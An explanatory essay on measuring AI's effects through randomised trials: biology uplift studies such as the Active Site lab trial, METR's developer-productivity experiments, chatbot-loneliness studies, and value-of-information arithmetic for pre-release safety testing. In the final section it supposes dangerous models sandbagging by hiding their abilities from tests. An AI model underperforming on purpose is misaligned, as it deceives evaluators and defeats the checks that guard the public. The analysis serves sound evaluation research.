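Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they have to use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. After a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues proposed five requirements for a good proxy in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Above all, it must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. It should also be so hard that hardly anyone succeeds without AI, resemble something a real attacker would do, divide into parts that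 people can attempt separately, and produce a result that depends as little as possible on an observer's opinion. But when a task is so hard that hardly anyone completes it, researchers have very few successes to compare.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, working alone in a fully equipped laboratory.

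The trial modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a further task in measuring RNA. The virus causes no disease and cannot multiply by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves.

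Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers shuffled the groups' samples together before passing them to staff who did not know who had used AI.

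The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The researchers later lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before learning which group each participant was in.

An institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, approved the plan. Participants gave their consent and could leave without losing pay for the time they had spent. An advisory board considered the ethical risks of publishing the results before it authorised publication. Two funders, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

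| Task | Internet only | AI and internet | 95% range for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | −5.6 to 13.4 |

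On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse. Its success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two nearly equal. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every range in the table includes zero.

Cell culture comes closest to showing a clear effect. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But this analysis excludes people based on their attendance after randomisation, so the groups may no longer be alike. The result for all 153 participants deserves more weight.

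Hong and colleagues also divided each task after the warm-up into steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of the 22 steps except the last step of cloning. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Under a statistical model that uses only the furthest step each person reached, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

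Another model pools all five tasks and estimates that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after finding that few people had completed the tasks, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for testing whether AI helped in this one.

Participants may not have got the most out of the models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a beginner might well want a second opinion on whether cells look healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but this comparison is observational because they chose how much to use it.

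### What experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the outcome.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
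|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, gave the least accurate estimates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

The overall forecast implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, slightly more than doubling it. The trial contradicts the 15-point increase, because its range for the difference ends at 6.9 points. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many beginners would succeed with AI, but they could still have been right about the proportional effect, because the trial's range for the ratio of success rates extends to 2.62.

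Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

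Such modest changes seem reasonable, since the trial covers only one obstacle to an attack. The result is more useful for judging how much weight to give written tests. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By the time of the trial, a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of this kind, but AI had evidently not made beginners competent in the laboratory.

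### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A trial can miss a real effect because it is too small. Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed with the internet alone and 10% with AI. With n people in each group, the difference a trial observes varies by chance around the true 5 points, with a standard error of

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ n] = √(0.1375 ÷ n).

By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because results fall more than 0.84 standard errors below their average only 20% of the time. So

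0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.1375 ÷ n),

n = 2.8² × 0.1375 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431.

The trial would need about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total, more than five times as many as Active Site had. Active Site tested only whether AI helped, not whether it hindered, which lowers the requirement to about 340 per group, still more than four times as many as it had.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, with success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. They calculated afterwards that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

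When success rates are low, detecting the same relative improvement generally takes more participants. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes 78 people per group, compared with about 2,300 for a rise from 1% to 2%. Small improvements can also multiply across tasks. If AI raised success on each of the three core tasks by a factor of 1.2, and the tasks were independent, success on all three would rise by a factor of 1.7, which this trial would probably have missed.

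How much this matters depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. If AI also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The trial's range ends below 10 points, which is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models. But the trial concerned a simpler virus, and it does not exclude a rise of 5 points, which could also be serious.

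In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard conventions prioritise the wrong error for risks like these. An ordinary trial accepts a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, although missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, which requires about 715 people per group in the example above.

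Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect they could tolerate and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The Active Site result is reassuring by that standard, because its range ends at 2.62, but the trial is too small to rule out a doubling, if even that would be intolerable. Researchers therefore need to defend the limit they choose.

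Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, but this ratio works badly when success is rare. If some people succeed with AI and nobody in the control group does, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has created a new ability. But if 1% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial of Active Site's size would still produce an infinite ratio by chance about a quarter of the time.

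Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much and outcomes are too hard to measure for such tests, so researchers should instead record in detail where and how AI helps. In their pilot, three of the five volunteers with AI completed a harmless procedure with bacteria at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would still put the AI group at least this far ahead about 26% of the time. The observations were more informative, showing for instance that an earlier version of the AI kept telling people to press red buttons that the equipment did not have.

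This is a good argument against small trials that report only a yes-or-no result. It is less convincing against larger randomised comparisons, because watching people use AI does not show how they would have done without it. A trial can report a range for the effect and keep the detailed records, as Active Site did.

### Where the advice went wrong

Those records later changed the interpretation of the result. One popular explanation for the lack of uplift was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and a chatbot cannot easily pass on. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and the American research organisation RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. The paper concentrates on molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA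 and a suitable way to join them before doing anything by hand. A model can help with that choice through text alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used a wrong combination of DNA pieces and another four an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. The original count had implied a success rate of 21%, which made the handiwork seem to be the obstacle. It had treated 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, although many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

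If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate in cloning would have been about 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. This estimate is generous because the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands, and some of the others might have failed later anyway. The recount covers only the AI group. By the original count, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

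The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, which may explain part of the missing uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. Better advice would not remove every obstacle, though, since 17 of the 29 people who had made a workable choice still failed.

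### Studies that found larger effects

Studies that measure answers or plans instead of laboratory results have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure.

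On a test of practical virology problems, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The comparison is less well controlled than Active Site's, because only 47 participants were randomly assigned to have AI or not, while the other ten alternated between the two in a fixed order. The effect is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

The age of the models cannot explain why the two studies differ, since both used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance is also a poor explanation. Converted to an odds ratio, the Active Site result is about 0.8, with a range that ends near 3, and two studies of the same effect would rarely differ this much.

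The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. When a task requires only a correct answer, participants can copy one from the model, and the models alone often beat the beginners who were using them. In the laboratory, participants with a correct answer still have weeks of manual work to do. One of the computer tasks supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the research paper on which a virology problem was based, and AI then provided no advantage (53% with it, 58% without), perhaps because participants no longer needed help finding the information. An error in the task's instructions makes this result less certain.

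In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to the company's system card. Zhang and colleagues note that such findings contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safety rules, but also that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. The trial measured the quality of the written plans. A good plan is useful to an attacker, but Active Site's results show how much can still go wrong when beginners try to carry one out.

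Planning studies do not all find uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon asked non-experts to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI only for radiological attacks, although some AI-assisted instructions in other areas were as good as an expert's.

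In Amazon's study, one group planned without AI on the first day and revised the plans with it on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time. The comparison between people who had AI from the start and people who never had it avoids this problem.

### Trials that outlast the models they test

Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. The AI group got two of them, GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Since everyone in the group got them at the same time, the comparison with the internet group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models. A developer can also change a model without telling anyone. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a planned study had begun to refuse more requests, though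 its name had stayed the same.

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. Together with the reanalysis, this is a strong reason not to use the trial's 2.62 as an upper limit for current models.

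The trial is still informative about people. It established that about 7% of beginners can complete the core tasks in eight weeks with the internet alone, where experts had disagreed about how many could, and it identified steps where beginners fail even with good advice. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker might not have. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help, and become much better at using AI than the participants, who had four hours of training.

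After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The reanalysis, which they had not seen, makes the 2026 forecast look low.

Researchers would like to infer the effect of a new model from an old trial. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) prove when this is possible for systems that support decisions, such as software that alerts doctors to a patient in danger. Where the new system gives the same output as the old one, the old results still apply, after allowing for how much users trust each system. Where it gives an output that nobody in the trial received, the result could be anything. Suppose two systems agree in 80% of cases, 10% of those cases end in success, and trust makes no difference. The new system's overall success rate is then between 8% and 28%.

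Chen and Oberst advise testing several models in the same trial, so that a later model is more likely to agree with at least one of them. The method suits systems with a few possible outputs. In a conversation lasting weeks, a new model will almost never give the same advice as a tested model throughout, so the range of possible effects would be too wide to be useful.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on written tests and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a set limit. That would save time, but researchers need results from many models to fit a formula for the prediction, and Active Site's trial provides only one estimate for a mixture of models. Tests that no longer distinguish between models would not help with the prediction.

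Another proposal is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the written tests that developers can apply to every release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology tests ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Expanding it to 860 people would cost about $11 million at the same cost per person, but less if many of the costs are fixed. Staff may be harder to find than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

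Regular trials would still produce results only months after a model's release. This delay may be acceptable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely in the meantime, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards when the results arrive. For an open-weight model, the results would come too late, so the trial would have to finish before the release.

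## Questions studied by both observation and experiment

Researchers cannot check a biology uplift trial against ordinary use, because people who try to build a virus do not publish their attempts. Programming with AI and talking to chatbots are far more common and less dangerous, so researchers have used both observation and experiments to study how much AI speeds up software development and AI research, and whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely or dependent.

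How much AI speeds up AI researchers matters for safety. If a company's AI helps its researchers work faster, the company gets its next AI sooner, and that one may speed them up again. If this effect is strong, it would leave less time to test each model.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran with the tools of early 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, lasting two hours on average, from large software projects on which they had worked for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Those who used it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

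S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

AI increased the time developers took to complete tasks by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists one of 38%.

The trial's result and the developers' own estimates contradict each other, since both concern the same people, tasks and tools. The trial deserves more trust because it compared tasks that people actually did with and without AI, whereas a developer estimating AI's effect has to imagine doing a finished task the other way. The trial was also unusually realistic for an experiment, since the developers chose the work and submitted it to their own projects.

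Defining the tasks before random assignment also prevented an error in measuring output. Earlier field studies had found that AI raised output by 14 to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Those counts can rise without more work being done if programs get wordier or people split their work into smaller pieces.

The slowdown has since ended. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the trial contributed to it, and many of the features they examined were specific to experts working on mature projects with high standards.

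### Why METR changed the design

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

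The later figures suggest a speed-up, but METR (2026) calls them "only very weak evidence" of its size. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

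METR randomised tasks only after developers had submitted them, and the developers had held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The comparison was still fair for the submitted tasks, but randomisation could not correct for the missing ones.

Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If people drop the slowest tasks in the no-AI condition, the comparison is biased because working without AI looks faster than it is. METR thought this problem was less serious than the selection of people and tasks. It also found the recorded times unreliable for developers who did other work while an AI agent was running.

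METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. The selection it describes supports this, but the trial cannot show how much larger the speed-up was.

### What the bigger numbers measure

Surveys and company records give much higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

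Even perfectly accurate answers would differ, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. When AI halves the time each pull request takes, the engineer writes eight in the same four hours.

- The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%.

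The gain in value lies between METR's figures for the old and new work, because the extra pull requests are worth something but were not worth the time they took to write without AI. If AI lets developers write pull requests five times as fast, and each used to take five hours, the two figures are 67% and 200%. One formula for value puts the true gain at 124%. Placing the gain between the two figures assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in 2025 did not know this.

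Counts of code are harder still to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the same figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when an AI writes most of the lines, so the code count does not establish a doubling.

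Observation reveals problems that a trial of separate tasks can miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports on records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. The records cannot show that AI caused the bugs, but they are a reason to measure the whole team's work in the next experiment.

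AI companies hold the most relevant records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the question.

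### Comparing two models instead of removing AI

One way to keep enthusiasts in a trial is to let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of active work to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, so the speed-up was

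8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

Participants in the pilot did not have to give up AI and could not hold back tasks. But this design does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, so the pilot's figure of 1.8 neither contradicts nor updates the 19% slowdown of 2025.

The pilot also covers a single task with a clear numerical goal, which probably suits AI agents better than deciding what to research. If such work takes up a quarter of a researcher's time and the newer model changes nothing else, the same job would take 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.89 of the original time, making the researcher about 12.5% faster rather than 80%. The pilot is good evidence that newer models speed up some AI research, but the overall effect depends on the rest of the job.

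A study of social scientists allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers who chose to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who did not, and that an AI grader rated their work more highly. Anthropic also recruited researchers who had not adopted the tools and gave 400 randomly chosen members of this group two months' free use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

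The adopters' larger output may therefore be partly due to the kind of researcher who adopts early. But both results could be right, because early adopters may be the people who gain most, and six months is a short time to finish a paper. The control group also used AI (35% used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of the researchers given access), so the trial measured the effect of being offered a tool, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

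### The paired studies of chatbot use

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of how ChatGPT affects its users. OpenAI's study combined usage logs with a survey. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, a four-week trial with 981 people. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that in both studies heavy use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less socialising, though most people treated ChatGPT as a neutral tool.

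In their randomised trial, Fang and colleagues assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. They asked everyone to talk for at least five minutes a day but otherwise let participants choose, and average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore does not confirm the pattern in the logs experimentally.

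The finding about heavy use is therefore observational even in the trial. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. The logs have the same weakness, so the agreement between the two studies adds little to the case that heavy use causes loneliness.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both changes. This helps explain why news reports on the studies seem to conflict. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a newsletter article, says ChatGPT may ease loneliness, while Platformer stresses that heavy users were lonelier. Average loneliness can fall over time even if heavy users are lonelier than light ones, and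 neither finding shows what the chatbot caused.

The evidence that text and voice have different effects is stronger, but the main analysis weakens it. At equal minutes of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. But the assigned mode also affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who used it for six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice group but would have been unusually keen in the text group. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore compares different kinds of people, which undoes part of the randomisation. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text would look worse than it is. Comparing whole groups, regardless of minutes, would avoid this problem.

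### Trials that add or remove a chatbot

Later trials included the missing comparison group. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports on an experiment with 12,365 French adults. Half had to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family.

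This is causal evidence from a large sample that such conversations can increase loneliness. It is less realistic than the logs in one respect, because researchers told people to have the conversations. Someone who turns to a chatbot during a sleepless night may react differently from someone completing a daily assignment.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect that would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people face to face, and some wrote that they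 had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

These participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The effect therefore differs from the one in France, where the conversations were personal, but both trials suggest that AI can displace human company.

Zhao and colleagues also provide the best evidence on heavy use. The effect of giving up chatbots was unrelated to how much time people said they spent with AI each day, although people who had held an account for longer benefited more. The first result counts against a simple link between minutes and loneliness, because if every extra minute made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most. However, the minutes were the participants' own estimates, and the researchers did not randomise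 them.

Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the trial, but this result is less secure because only 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey, against 76% of the two-week group, so the remaining people may no longer have been comparable. The two-week group also reported a drop in AI use relative to the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The programmers' accounts of their own behaviour also differed from a more direct measure.

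The benefit of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. 404 Media reports that in a trial with 300 first-semester students, two weeks of daily messages with another student reduced loneliness by about 9%. Messaging a chatbot reduced it by about 2%, the same as writing one sentence a day in a journal. A company could truthfully advertise that students felt less lonely after using its chatbot, even though the journal worked equally well.

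Whether use causes dependence remains largely unresolved. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among heavy users, but dependence could cause heavy use as easily as result from it. Problematic use did not differ significantly between the groups at Zhao and colleagues' follow-up. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, for example by capping some at ten minutes a day and others at an hour, and follow them for longer than a month.

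### Carrying a result over to other people

Experiments on both questions tend to miss the people most attached to AI. METR lost developers who would not work without it, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give it up for $40 a week. Their results may therefore not generalize to the people they missed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* extends this concern to settings, treatments and outcomes.

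Researchers can sometimes correct for such differences by reweighting. They estimate the effect separately for each type of case in the trial, then average the estimates using each type's share of the population they care about:

effect in the new population = Σ (effect for type x in the trial) × (share of type x in the new population).

METR's second trial can serve as an example. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The overall estimate of 6% would result if about one task in seven was of the first type. Now suppose that half the tasks at some company are of that type. Treating the speed-ups as cuts in the average task's time, the estimate for the company is

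0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 5% = 8.5%.

This is valid only if the trial was sound and the two types capture every difference that changes the effect. AI must help equally in the trial and at the company on tasks where a developer expects to save an hour. The tools must also be the same, which is rarely true for long. Every type of task at the company must have appeared in the trial, which is the positivity requirement applied to the people and tasks included in a study.

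The tasks that developers held back break this last condition. On the one that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the saving is 90%. If a tenth of the company's tasks are like that, 40% are of the 12% type and half are of the 5% type, the estimate becomes

0.1 × 90% + 0.4 × 12% + 0.5 × 5% = 16.3%.

A tenth of the tasks has almost doubled the answer, and the 90% figure comes from one developer's remark, not from the trial. Reweighting the submitted tasks could not have supplied that figure. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues could reweight their results by age or daily use, but they could say little about people who use AI mainly for companionship, because few such people took part.

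The remedy is to recruit the missing people, which is getting expensive. METR plans to consider shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. In its survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards that figure as weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, a trial that took the tools away for a month would have to pay about that much to attract even half of workers.

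## When a test is worth its risk

A trial that takes AI tools away from workers costs money, and testing a model without safeguards can also harm people outside the test. Whether either is worth doing depends on the decision it is meant to inform. In decision theory, the "value of information" is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker gets the evidence first.

### The value of a result

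Suppose that releasing a model is worth +10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, counting the gains and losses of everyone affected. Withholding it is worth 0, and the developer sees a 10% chance of danger. Without a test, release is worth on average

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11,

so the developer should withhold the model.

Now add a test that flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of safe ones (its specificity). If the developer releases the model only when the test clears it, the average outcome is

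(0.9 × 0.95 × 10) − (0.1 × 0.1 × 200) = 8.55 − 2 = 6.55.

The alternative was worth 0, so the test is worth 6.55. A perfect test would be worth 9, which is the most any evidence could be worth here.

The test is valuable because a clear result changes the decision. Release breaks even when the chance of danger is 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%, and a clear result lowers that chance from 10% to about 1.2%. A less sensitive test lowers it by less. With sensitivity s, the value is

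8.55 − 20 × (1 − s),

which reaches zero when s is about 57%. Below that point, even a cleared model is too risky to release, so the developer would withhold it whatever the test found and might as well not run it. Sandbagging could have this effect by itself. If half of all dangerous models hid their abilities, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 45%.

Tests need to be more sensitive when the possible harm is greater. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model were 2,000 instead of 200, a test would need a sensitivity of almost 96% to have any value. Even the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift trials would be slightly too low.

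With the original payoffs, the test can also change the decision only if the developer's initial estimate of danger is between about 0.3% and 32%. Below that range, the developer would dismiss a flag as a probable false alarm. Above it, a clear result would not be reassuring enough to change the decision. A developer outside the range might still want the test to persuade others.

Testing can also cause an accident. Suppose this happens 1% of the time when the model is dangerous and never when it is safe. If an accident costs C, the expected cost is

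0.1 × 0.01 × C = 0.001 × C,

which cancels the value of the test when C reaches 6,550. That is about 33 times the harm from releasing a dangerous model. An accident that did only as much harm as a release, 200, would have to happen about a third of the time to make the test a bad idea.

There are two reasons not to rely on this margin, even though it looks generous. The model under test may have no safeguards, so an accident could do far more harm than one involving the guarded public version. The people who run the test may also leave harm to bystanders out of the calculation. A developer that gets all of the 6.55 and bears little of the harm from an accident will test too readily.

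### Beliefs that survive because nobody tests them

If the developer has no test and withholds the model, it gets no new evidence to correct the 10% estimate. Economists study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so someone who wrongly believes that a machine pays badly may avoid it and never discover the mistake.

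In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild applied this idea to a shop that does not know how its customers respond to prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises his result that even a seller who follows the best possible strategy may never learn the truth. The paper illustrates this with two theories of demand. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p on one theory and 0.8 − 0.3p on the other. If the seller gives the second theory a two-thirds chance, the weighted average probability of a sale is 1 − 0.5p, and expected revenue, p × (1 − 0.5p), is highest at a price of 1.

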